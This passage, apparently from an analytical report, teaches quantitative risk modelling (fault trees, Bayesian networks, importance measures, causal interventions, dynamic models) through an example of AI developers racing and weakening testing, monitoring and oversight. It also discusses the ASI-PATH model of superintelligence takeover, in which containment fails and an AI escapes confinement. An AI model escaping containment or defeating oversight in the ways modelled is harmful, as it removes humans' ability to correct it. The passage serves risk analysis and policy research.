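| Any one of the four measures is enough | Success at both stages is necessary | 0.53 |
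| All four measures are necessary | Success at both stages is necessary | 0.97 |

The failure probabilities are the same in every row, so the difference comes only from the gates. AND and OR are the two extremes, and the actual case could lie between them, with any two of the four measures being enough.

Even a small doubt about a gate can matter more than careful work on the probabilities below it. The running example assumes that catastrophe needs all three safeguards to fail. If one failure were enough, the probability of catastrophe would be 0.45. An analyst who gives that possibility a 10% chance should raise the overall estimate from 0.038 to 0.080.

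A gate can also be uncertain when no question mark is attached to it. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the superintelligence fails. They then write that an ASI gains its decisive advantage if takeoff happens *and* nobody contains the result. If the two failures are independent and each has a probability of 0.5, OR gives 0.75 and AND gives 0.25. AND fits their definition better, because a superintelligence that remains contained has not gained the advantage.

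### Numbers for ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum gave the model no probabilities, saying that many of the inputs were highly uncertain and would need significant research. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later supplied some for the top level. They compared the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on three of the six conditions, and set the other three to 1 for convenience. The probabilities are their own reading of the two men's arguments:

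| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Human attempts to make goals safe fail | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

The product is 0.51 with Bostrom's numbers and 0.10 with Goertzel's. The weighted version gives 0.25, and equal weights give 0.26. Baum and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and produced with little effort. They think 0.25 is probably too high, partly because it is not certain that anyone will create a seed AI.

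The averaging also takes the shortcut described in the previous section. Baum and colleagues average the two views separately for each condition and then multiply, which assumes that finding Bostrom right about one condition would not change the probability that he is right about the others. If one of the two men is right about every condition, and each is equally likely to be that one, the result is the average of 0.51 and 0.10, or about 0.31 instead of 0.26.

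None of these numbers apply to the arrows from the decision nodes. Baum and colleagues do discuss one decision, confinement, and conclude that cutting an AI off from the outside world makes escape harder but may also prevent the AI from learning human values. They leave the size of both effects to later research. The original diagram has an arrow from confinement to escape but none to goal safety, although Barrett and Baum had described their arrows as only illustrative.

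### Are the influences only guesses?

The obvious objection to all these models is that nobody has measured the influences. A panel estimates the weights for time pressure, and people with even less experience would have to estimate the strength of an arrow from racing to testing. Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier data to calibrate against.

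Røed and colleagues answer that their probabilities express uncertainty, so there are no true values to check them against. They add that requiring proof of every distribution would have made risk analysis impossible. They want broad groups of experts to supply the numbers so that the people affected can trust the process. This is a fair defence of using judgement, but the numbers can still be bad even if people trust the process.

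A better reply is that leaving an influence out also assigns it a value, namely zero. The missing arrow from confinement to goal safety, for instance, amounts to a claim that confinement has no effect on what an AI learns. In the running example, an analyst might know that each safeguard fails 22% of the time overall but have to guess how much racing matters:

| P(failure) under racing | P(failure) without racing | P(catastrophe) |
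|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.0106 |
| 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.0169 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0382 |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.0787 |

The first row shows the model without the arrow. If the third row is correct, an analyst who guesses half the real influence still gets closer to the right figure than one who leaves it out. Guessing too high can also do harm, since the last row is about twice the correct figure. The analyst should therefore report results for a range of influences, including zero only if someone believes there is no influence.

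Assigning 0.5 to every event isn't neutral either. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, warn that when analysts represent ignorance by treating all values as equally likely, the result depends on the structure of the model. In ASI-PATH, each kind of attempt at goal safety has ten ways to fail under OR gates. If each has a probability of 0.5, the attempt fails 99.9% of the time. Assigning 0.5 to each of the six top conditions instead gives a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. An analyst could change the result substantially just by dividing an event into more parts.

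Barrett and Baum recommend asking AI experts about a model's structure and forecasting experts about its numbers. They also want models to include intermediate steps that people can check before the final outcome. The influence of racing on testing could be one of these, because evaluators could record how much time they had for each test and which flaws they missed. A few dozen records would not settle how strong that influence is, but they could show whether 0.22 in both states is still believable.

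## Ranking causes and estimating the effect of interventions

Someone who has calculated a 0.0382 probability of catastrophe will usually want to know which cause to tackle first. Engineers use importance measures, which quantify how much each event in a model contributes to the top event. These are quick to calculate, but they depend on how the analyst drew the model. Some also measure the effect of eliminating a cause completely, which few policies achieve.

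### Four standard measures

*Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) defines the most common measures. In the table, "certain" and "impossible" mean that the analyst sets the event's probability to 1 or 0 and solves the model again.

| Measure | Definition | Value for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | P(top event) if the event is certain, minus P(top event) if it is impossible | 0.125 − 0.001 = 0.124 |
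| Fussell-Vesely importance | P(event) given that the top event has occurred | 0.0375 / 0.0382 = 0.98 |
| Risk achievement worth | P(top event) if the event is certain, divided by P(top event) | 0.125 / 0.0382 = 3.3 |
| Risk reduction worth | P(top event), divided by P(top event) if the event is impossible | 0.0382 / 0.001 = 38 |

An event's Birnbaum importance is the probability that the other events turn out so that this event decides the outcome. For a race it is 12.4%, the share of worlds in which a race would lead to a catastrophe that would not happen without it.

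In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth for choosing improvements and risk achievement worth for deciding what most needs to be kept in good order. Catastrophe would be 38 times less likely if there were no chance of a race, and 3.3 times as likely if a race were certain.

Both ratios depend on the probability of racing. If that probability were 0.9, the risk achievement worth would fall to 1.1 and the risk reduction worth would rise to 113, while the Birnbaum importance would stay at 0.124. Someone who thinks a race is almost inevitable and looks only at risk achievement worth could conclude that racing hardly matters.

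Analysts also use the name Fussell-Vesely for two different quantities. The first is the share of catastrophes in which the event occurs, which for racing is 0.98. The second, which Russell and colleagues give for IRRAS, is the share of the risk that would vanish without the event, which for racing is (0.0382 − 0.001) / 0.0382 = 0.974. The second is slightly smaller because some catastrophes that happen during a race would have happened anyway. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, call the second quantity the fractional contribution and argue that analysts should use it to set priorities.

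That choice matters more for some other events in the fault tree with one inhibit gate for each safeguard:

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Fractional contribution | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.124 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 3.3 | 38 |
| Testing cut short | 0.068 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary failure of testing | 0.049 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

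Racing ranks first on every measure. The other two events swap places on risk achievement worth because an ordinary failure can also contribute to a catastrophe without a race.

### How the encoding changes the ranking

Smith and colleagues describe importance measures as information about the basic events that appear in a tree's cut sets. An analyst who encodes racing in some other way may therefore get a different score for it, or none:

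| Encoding of racing | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared event under three inhibit gates | 0.98 | 3.3 | 38 |
| One inhibit gate above the whole tree | 1 | 3.3 | Infinite |
| A separate copy for each safeguard (score of each copy) | 0.68 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| House event | None | None | None |
| Averaged into the safeguards' failure probabilities | None | None | None |

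Connecting racing through a gate above the whole tree puts it in the only cut set, so it gets the maximum Fussell-Vesely score of 1. Testing, monitoring and oversight are in the same cut set and also score 1, so the measure can't rank the four. If the tree instead contains three separate copies of racing, racing looks like three moderate problems rather than one large one.

The last two rows are the most misleading, because racing is missing from the printed list and a reader may conclude that it is unimportant. If the analyst has given each safeguard its average failure probability of 0.22, the list contains three safeguards with identical scores. If the analyst has used a house event, the scores of the other events also depend on whether racing is on or off. "Testing cut short" has a risk reduction worth of 5 when racing is on and no effect when it is off. Given a probability for racing,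 the analyst can still calculate the importance of racing by hand from the two runs.

The scores also depend on the approximation used to quantify the cut sets. SAPHIRE calculates importance from the minimal cut set upper bound, which would give racing a risk reduction worth of 48 instead of 38.

Such rankings need care because a group of components can matter even if no single member does, as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards points out in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the NRC. The "cut short" events are a milder case of this. Each has a risk reduction worth of only 4.7, but preventing all three would reduce the risk by a factor of 38, as much as ending the race would. A rule that protected safeguards from commercial pressure could in principle prevent all three while developers kept racing.

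The committee also calls the thresholds for "important" somewhat arbitrary. One scheme it cites puts a component in the high category if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1. All seven basic events in the running example would qualify, so this threshold, which is meant for nuclear plants with thousands of components, would not distinguish between them.

### Comparing policies

The committee prefers to calculate the effect of each option on the overall risk directly, and to use importance measures where that is difficult. In a model as small as the running example, the direct calculation is easy:

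| Policy | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0382 |
| Halve the probability of racing | 0.0196 |
| Halve testing's failure probabilities, with and without racing | 0.0191 |
| Halve testing's failure probability during a race only | 0.0195 |
| Halve testing's failure probability without a race only | 0.0379 |
| Halve both the probability of racing and testing's failure probabilities | 0.0098 |

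Racing ranked first by a wide margin, but halving its probability reduces the risk slightly less than halving the failure probabilities of one safeguard. A catastrophe requires all three safeguards to fail, so halving the failure probabilities of any one of them halves the risk. Halving the probability of racing cuts the risk by a little less than half, because some catastrophes happen without a race.

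The fourth and fifth rows show that the value of an improvement depends heavily on whether companies maintain it under competitive pressure. A testing standard that companies follow only when they are in no hurry would be almost worthless, even if it halved failures in 70% of worlds.

The table isn't enough to choose a policy, because the results of 0.0196 and 0.0191 are nearly equal and the costs may be very different. Suppose that better testing costs $1 billion and an agreement that halves the probability of racing costs $5 billion. Testing then reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.0191 per billion dollars and the agreement by 0.0037. If the costs were reversed, the agreement would give the larger reduction per dollar. *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* describes the usual rule of funding projects in order of expected value per unit of cost.

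That rule needs adjusting here because each policy reduces the value of the other. The agreement reduces the risk by 0.0186 on its own, but by only 0.0093 once better testing is in place. An analyst should therefore recalculate the ratios after each choice. The running example may also undervalue the agreement, because it assumes that the dangerous model already exists. If less racing made developers less likely to train such a model, the agreement would have a benefit that the table doesn't include.

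### Observing a race and imposing one

An analyst may set an event's probability to 1 either because they have learned that the event happened or because they want to know what would follow if someone made it happen.

Observing a failed test raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.174, partly because the failure is evidence of a race. If a saboteur disables the test, the failure is not evidence of a race, and the probability of catastrophe is 0.082, the chance that monitoring and oversight both fail.

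Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the effects of interventions. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y after someone observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability after someone brings X about. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Galles and Pearl, 2013) uses a garden sprinkler as an example. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. To calculate the effect of turning it on, the analyst deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, sets the sprinkler to "on" and leaves every other probability table unchanged.

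For racing, observing and intervening have given the same answer so far, because racing had no parents. Suppose now that international hostility (G) has probability 0.4. Developers race with probability 0.6 if there is hostility and 0.1 if there isn't, so the overall probability of racing is still 0.3. Hostility also makes oversight harder, for instance because governments stop sharing information:

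| Racing? | Hostility? | P(oversight fails) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0.235 |
| No | No | 0.06 |

Testing and monitoring still depend only on racing. These numbers leave every earlier result unchanged. Oversight still fails with probability 0.5 if a race is observed and 0.1 if its absence is observed, and the total is still 0.0382.

Hostility is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. After observing a race, an analyst should raise the probability of hostility from 0.4 to 0.24/0.30 = 0.8. Imposing a race leaves it at 0.4. The formula for an imposed race is the network's usual product without the factor for racing:

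P(G, T, M, O | do(R)) = P(G) × P(T | R) × P(M | R) × P(O | R, G)

Adding up the cases where all three safeguards fail gives:

P(catastrophe | do(R)) = 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.30) = 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10

The other cases work in the same way:

| Situation | P(hostility) | P(oversight fails) | P(catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing observed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Racing imposed | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
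| No racing observed | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| No racing imposed | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| Racing observed, then stopped before the safeguards are needed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

About a fifth of the apparent effect of racing was due to hostility. The last row is probably the most useful to a government that already sees a race. Ending the race would greatly reduce the risk, but the remaining risk would be twice that observed in calm industries, because the hostility that helped start the race would still be weakening oversight.

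*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) proposes importance measures that allow for this. One of them, interventional risk reduction worth, divides the overall risk by the risk after an intervention. For racing, it is 0.0382 / 0.0013 = 29 instead of 38.

They also show how confounding can lead an engineer to make a system worse. In their invented example, a car's camera misses 5.5% of objects overall, but fewer in bright images. Images are mostly bright when the sun is out, and sunny weather itself makes objects easier to detect. An engineer who overlooks this might add a filter that brightens every image, which raises the miss rate to 5.66%. A filter that aims for medium brightness, as the causal analysis recommends, lowers it to 5.39%.

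The same error can occur in simulations. Borgonovo and Smith estimate importance measures by running a simulation once and counting outcomes. For example, if 375 of the 3,000 simulated worlds with racing, out of 10,000 in total, ended in catastrophe, the estimate would be 0.125. Counting is much faster than rerunning the simulation with each event forced on or off, and the two methods agree closely in their example of pumps and valves because those components fail independently. With hostility in the model, counting would give 0.125, while forcing racing on would give 0.10.

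An analyst can also separate an influence's effects by the route they take. Hostility raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.008 to 0.083. If it affected only racing, the higher figure would be 0.045, and if it affected only oversight, 0.016. The two separate increases add up to less than the total because hostility does most damage when it both causes a race and weakens oversight. Gansch and colleagues calculate path-specific effects for traffic density, which affects two sensors in a self-driving car. One path accounts for 82% of the effect of heavy traffic and the other, on its own, for 2%, so an engineer would know which sensor to improve first.

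### What fault trees and event trees need

Standard fault trees avoid confounding by assuming that basic events are independent. As Gansch and colleagues point out, an analyst can then read the usual importance measures as effects of interventions. But the tree omits any common cause of racing and oversight failures unless the analyst adds one.

To answer the hostility question, the analyst has to make hostility a basic event and racing the output of a gate. Racing then occurs if it starts for other reasons (probability 0.1) OR if hostility is present AND sets off a race (probability 5/9 given hostility). Hostility also needs its own route to oversight failure. The tree needs an extra event for hostility and racing together, because a noisy-OR gate would give oversight failure a probability of 0.43 in that case instead of 0.55.

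The analyst also needs a rule for intervening on a gate. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) provides one by giving every event its own equation. An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the racing gate to true does not change hostility, so the result is 0.10.

Under their approach, two trees with the same cut sets can behave differently as causal models. Their example is an online "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where volunteers and a lock operator watch for migrating fish. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails OR if the volunteers AND the operator both fail to raise the alarm. This is logically equivalent to (electricity fails OR volunteers fail) AND (electricity fails OR operator fails). A tree built from the second version would have the same cut sets but would lack the event "nobody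 raised the alarm", so an analyst could not use it to work out what a backup alarm would do. Similarly, once racing is the output of a gate, the cut sets contain hostility and the other origins of a race but not racing itself, so an analyst who keeps only the cut sets can no longer intervene on racing or rank it.

The order of the forks in an event tree doesn't affect the total, but they must be in causal order to estimate the effect of an intervention correctly. If hostility comes first, the analyst can set the racing branch to 1 on both sides and get the correct 0.10. If racing comes first, the hostility fork after it has a probability of 0.8, and setting racing to 1 gives an incorrect 0.125, even though nothing in the tree looks wrong. A Bayesian network with its arrow drawn from racing to hostility produces the same error.

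*Bayesian Learning of Causal Relationships for System Reliability* (2020) describes the corresponding operation for chain event graphs, in which the forced branch gets probability 1 and its alternatives get 0. It also allows for imperfect and uncertain interventions, which suit policy better than interventions that always work. For instance, a treaty that prevented four out of five races, whether or not there was hostility, would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 0.0087, compared with 0.0013 if it prevented every race.

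All of this assumes someone can estimate how hostility affects oversight. Galles and Pearl show that an analyst can sometimes do without data on the confounder. In the sprinkler example, the season affects the wetness of the pavement only through rain and the sprinkler, so data on rain can replace data on the season. If hostility harmed oversight only by stopping governments from sharing information, records of information sharing would be enough. But if it also harmed oversight in ways nobody recorded, even a long history of races and failures might not show how much racing itself contributes to the failures.

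### Decision nodes and the value of information

Pearl's method lets an analyst intervene on any variable in a causal network, even if nobody planned for that intervention. An influence diagram instead includes the available choices from the start, as ASI-PATH does with its five decisions. Galles and Pearl note that an influence diagram without a causal interpretation can evaluate only the actions its builder thought to include. The diagrams in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) also have a utility function, which gives a value to each outcome, so the analyst can calculate which choice has the highest expected value, with costs included.

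Analysts can also use an influence diagram to calculate the value of learning something before making a decision. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) compares two versions of a diagram that differ only in whether the decision-maker can observe a variable first. The value of information is the difference between the expected values of the two versions.

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a regulator can pay to halve the probabilities that testing fails. This would save an average of $6.25 billion if developers are racing, $0.05 billion if they aren't, and $1.91 billion if the regulator doesn't know. How much should the regulator pay to find out?

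| Cost of better testing | Best choice without knowing | Best choice after finding out | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 billion | Pay | Pay in either case | $0 |
| $1 billion | Pay | Pay only if there is a race | $0.665 billion |
| $2.5 billion | Don't pay | Pay only if there is a race | $1.125 billion |
| $7 billion | Don't pay | Don't pay in either case | $0 |

In the second row, paying without knowing whether there is a race gives an expected gain of 1.91 − 1 = $0.91 billion. Paying only in a race gives 0.3 × (6.25 − 1) = $1.575 billion, which is $0.665 billion more. The observed probabilities are correct here, even with hostility in the model, because the regulator is learning about the race, not changing it.

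Racing has the same four importance scores in every row, but learning about it is worth over a billion dollars in one row and nothing in two others. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that importance measures don't show whether an event would change a decision. If a regulator approves a project whenever the risk is below 0.1, the running example passes at 0.0382. Learning that developers are racing would reverse the decision, since the risk would then be 0.125. With a limit of 0.2, the project would be approved either way. Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, consider decision significance necessary at the design stage, when people can still reject a system.

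Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend the value of information as a measure of sensitivity partly because it is expressed in units such as euros, so an analyst can compare it directly with the price of a study. The figures in the table are upper limits because they assume that the regulator learns for certain whether a race is under way. If better testing costs $1 billion, an indicator that correctly identified 80% of races and 80% of calm periods would be worth $0.217 billion, about a third of the value of certainty.

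## Conditions that persist, change or respond to events

Regulations and races between AI developers tend to last for years, and both can change after an accident. A regulator who asks whether developers are racing this year will also want to know whether they will still be racing next year. Basic fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks describe a single period, so an analyst has to extend them to represent changes over time.

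### Ten years of risk

Suppose that 0.125 and 0.001 are the yearly probabilities of catastrophe with and without racing. The probability over ten years then depends on how long races last. If developers either race for all ten years (probability 0.3) or never race, it is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.875¹⁰) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.999¹⁰) = 0.221 + 0.007 = 0.23

If every year is a fresh draw with a 0.3 probability of racing, it is:

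1 − (1 − 0.0382)¹⁰ = 0.32

The average number of racing years is three in both cases. Persistence lowers the total probability of catastrophe because a catastrophe in any one year is enough, so the years act like inputs to an OR gate.

If developers are known to be racing this year, persistence instead raises the ten-year probability. It is 0.74 if the race lasts and 0.38 if whether they race is drawn afresh in each later year.

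Persistence also makes years without a catastrophe informative. If racing persists and nobody can observe it directly, five years without a catastrophe lower the probability of racing from 0.30 to 0.18, and the next year's risk from 0.038 to 0.023. If racing is instead drawn afresh each year, the risk stays at 0.038 no matter how many years pass without a catastrophe.

### Switches for each phase

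The simplest way to add time to a fault tree is to solve it once for each period. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that house events can give each period its own version of the tree. An analyst could represent a treaty that takes effect in year four by setting the house event "racing" to true for the first three years and false for the next seven. The ten-year probability would be 1 − 0.875³ × 0.999⁷ = 0.33.

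This calculation assumes that every safeguard starts afresh each year. La Band and Andrews (2004), in *Phased mission modelling using fault tree analysis*, warn against making the same assumption about the phases of a flight, such as take-off, cruising and landing. A part may fail in one phase but affect the flight only in a later one, so multiplying the reliabilities of the phases overstates the aircraft's reliability.

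Suppose a race ends after year one, but if testing missed a model's flaw during the race, that model stays in use. If there was no catastrophe in year one, the probability that testing missed the flaw is (0.5 − 0.125) / 0.875 = 0.43. Even if monitoring and oversight recover fully, the risk in year two is 0.43 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0043, more than four times the risk in a calm year.

Stamatelatos and colleagues suggest handling such leftovers by splitting a basic event into "occurs in interval 1" and "occurs in interval 2" under an OR gate. The analyst then assigns each minimal cut set to the latest interval among its events, because the last failure completes the accident. The number of cut sets grows quickly, and most standard software reports only one total for the whole period.

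The analyst also has to choose the switch settings before solving the tree, so a schedule of switches can represent a treaty that starts in year four, but not one that starts only if an accident happens.

### Gates that depend on order

Sometimes the order of two events matters more than their dates. For example, a race that starts after a test has finished can't make anyone hurry that test. A fault tree can represent this kind of dependence with a priority-AND gate, which produces its output only if its inputs occur in a stated order.

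Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a machine with a spare and a switch that brings the spare into use. If the switch breaks after the spare has taken over, nothing happens. If it breaks first, the machine stops when the main unit fails. When the switch fails at a constant rate λₛ and the main unit at a constant rate λₚ, the switch fails first with probability:

λₛ / (λₛ + λₚ)

The same formula gives the probability that a race starts before a test finishes. If races start at a rate of 0.25 a year and tests finish at a rate of one a year, that probability is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. An ordinary AND gate would include every case in which both events happen, in either order, so its probability would approach 1 over a long enough period.

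Walker and Papadopoulos (2007), in *Qualitative Temporal Analysis*, note that the original definition of the gate doesn't cover simultaneous inputs, and that some programs treat it as an ordinary AND gate when they look for cut sets. This shortcut can make a system look safer than it is, although people often defend it as cautious. In their example, a second spare starts only when a sensor detects that the first spare has stopped working. If the first spare fails before it is needed, the sensor never detects a stop, and the second spare stays idle. Two failures then stop the system, whereas the AND gate requires three.

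Priority-AND gates are a poor fit for racing itself. In Walker and Papadopoulos's version, an event that has become true stays true, so the end of a race has to be modeled as a second event. The functional dependency gate, another gate for time-dependent systems, forces other events to occur once a trigger has occurred, so using racing as the trigger would make every safeguard certain to fail.

### Why an ordinary network cannot contain a loop

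Suppose racing causes incidents, incidents lead governments to tighten regulation, and tighter regulation slows racing. Drawn as arrows, these effects form a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain.

A smaller loop shows what would go wrong. Suppose that regulation is tight exactly when developers are racing, and that developers race exactly when regulation is loose. The network's formula then gives every combination a probability of zero:

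| Racing? | Regulation | P(regulation given racing) | P(racing given regulation) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Loose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Tight | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No | Loose | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of all possible worlds should add up to 1, but these add up to 0. With less extreme numbers the total might happen to be 1, but nothing guarantees it.

Fault trees have the same restriction. If two systems send each other signals, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell the analyst to cut the loop by counting only failures that begin inside the system sending the signal. Applying that rule to racing and regulation would remove the feedback the analyst wanted to study.

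The contradiction disappears once each variable refers to a particular year. Racing in year one can lead to tight regulation in year two, which can end the race in year three. Every arrow runs forwards in time or stays within a year, so none leads back to its starting point.

A dynamic Bayesian network has a copy of each variable for every period. The analyst supplies probabilities for the first period and a rule for getting from one period to the next (*Temporal Properties of Conditional Independence in Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, 2025). Repeating the rule "unrolls" the network. The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, which analysts can update in the usual way (*Adaptive digital twins for predictive decision-making*, 2025).

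### One step from year one to year two

To keep the tables small, we can leave out the regulation node and let near misses affect racing directly. A near miss has probability 0.5 in a year with racing and 0.1 in a year without. A race continues into the next year with probability 0.5 after a near miss and 0.9 otherwise. If there is no race, one starts in the next year with probability 0.1.

| Year one | Probability | P(racing in year two) | Product |
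|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, near miss | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Racing, no near miss | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| No racing, near miss | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| No racing, no near miss | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 |

The probability of racing in year two is the sum of the products, 0.28.

Near misses slow races in this model. Intervening to cause a near miss gives a 0.22 probability of racing in year two, while intervening to prevent one gives 0.34. However, racing is more likely after an observed near miss (0.082 / 0.22 = 0.37) than after a year without one (0.198 / 0.78 = 0.25), because a near miss is evidence that a race is already under way, and this outweighs its calming effect. Someone comparing historical years could easily conclude, wrongly, that near misses encourage racing.

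Over ten years, the result depends heavily on how developers respond. If near misses and catastrophes are independent once the state of the race is known, repeating the step gives:

| P(race continues after a near miss) | P(catastrophe within ten years) |
|---|---|
| 0.5: near misses slow races | 0.26 |
| 0.9: near misses make no difference | 0.36 |
| 1.0: near misses prolong races | 0.40 |

### Do incidents slow races?

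Some evidence supports the first row. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, although a pause by one company doesn't end a race. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes one expert who expected developers to slow the race to avoid an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the backlash that would follow. Another said that racing increases lobbying for deregulation, which would weaken the feedback.

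*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for the second row, and in some cases the third. In its mathematical model of a race, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. A "warning shot" may convince both that a disaster would be worse than they thought, but the added harm is the same whether they lead or follow, so it doesn't affect their choice between the two. A developer that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up. The exception is an accident severe enough to bring in new rules, such as liability for damage, that change what developers stand to gain or lose.

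That conclusion assumes a winner-takes-all race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that AI development may not be such a race, and lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question. An analyst should therefore show the result for all three responses.

Better records would help, but people first have to agree on what to record. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that rules and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an AI incident. International aviation rules, by contrast, require investigations of near misses.

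### AI risk models that include time

Most current AI risk models are static, as Jackson and colleagues observe, but a few recent ones are not. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses Markov chains, in which a system moves with fixed probabilities between states such as normal operation and partial failure. The states describe a company's workflow, not the industry around it. *CENTRY* (2026) includes feedback over time: it keeps updating its estimates of the risks from one AI system and selects regulatory actions that influence what the system does next. Here "regulation" means controlling that single system.

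Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, comes much closer to the loop between racing and regulation. The model follows a leading country and a follower, and calculates the risk of catastrophe month by month:

hazard = (danger of current AI + danger of further progress × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the main scenario, a year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. Slower progress has a lasting benefit because people know more about safety when each new level of capability arrives. But it also exposes people to each level for more months.

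The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the flow of ideas shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. While the follower races, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country lowers that country's own probability of causing a catastrophe but raises the global probability. This is because the limit slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous level of capability. An analyst who modelled only the leading country would wrongly conclude that the limit lowers the global probability.

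Gan also finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain as it goes on. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in 5.74 months if it broke the agreement two years later. In one example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement only until month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative, including a 75% probability of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months, so the dates are not forecasts.

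In a simple dynamic network, the second year of a pause is exactly like the first, even though computing power has grown. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) lists two common simplifications that produce this result: the probability tables stay the same in every period, and the next state depends only on the present one. An analyst can relax the second by adding variables that carry the history forward, such as computing power or the number of past near misses. A developer's position in the race may be another such variable. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe choices depended on a player's position and on the rival's behaviour, though these findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, stylised game.

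### More parameters, frequent updates or simulation

The static running example needs seven probabilities. The dynamic version needs 12 for any number of years if its probability tables stay fixed, but more than 100 for ten years if the tables change every year. With AI advancing as fast as it has in 2026, fixed tables are hard to defend for a whole decade, but few experts could say how the tables for 2031 and 2032 should differ.

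Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping the model static and updating it often, though workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up. Frequent updates work well for questions about the current year but less well for estimating future risk. After a near miss, a static model raises the probability of racing to 0.68. An analyst who carried that figure into the next year would estimate a 0.086 risk of catastrophe. The dynamic model gives 0.047 because it accounts for the response to the near miss.

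Another option is agent-based modelling, which simulates individual actors and lets the feedback emerge from their choices. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulates self-interested AI developers and users, with media coverage that damages the reputation of developers who behave badly. Coverage can push developers towards safety, but not if the reporting is too unreliable or safety costs too much. This approach replaces an estimate of the probability that a scandal changes behaviour with assumptions about costs and how the actors learn. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) describes such simulations as useful for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction.

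For a forecast of several years, a small dynamic network is usually a better choice than a simulation. Only racing and near misses need links between years, and the analyst can test the few uncertain numbers one at a time. If a simulation is worth building, the analyst can still keep the fault tree. *Integrating Classical PRA Models Into Dynamic PRA* (Mandelli, Smith and Alfonsi) shows how to feed simulated event times into an existing tree. An AND gate then returns the time of its last input and an OR gate the time of its first, so the tree shows whether and when the accident happens.
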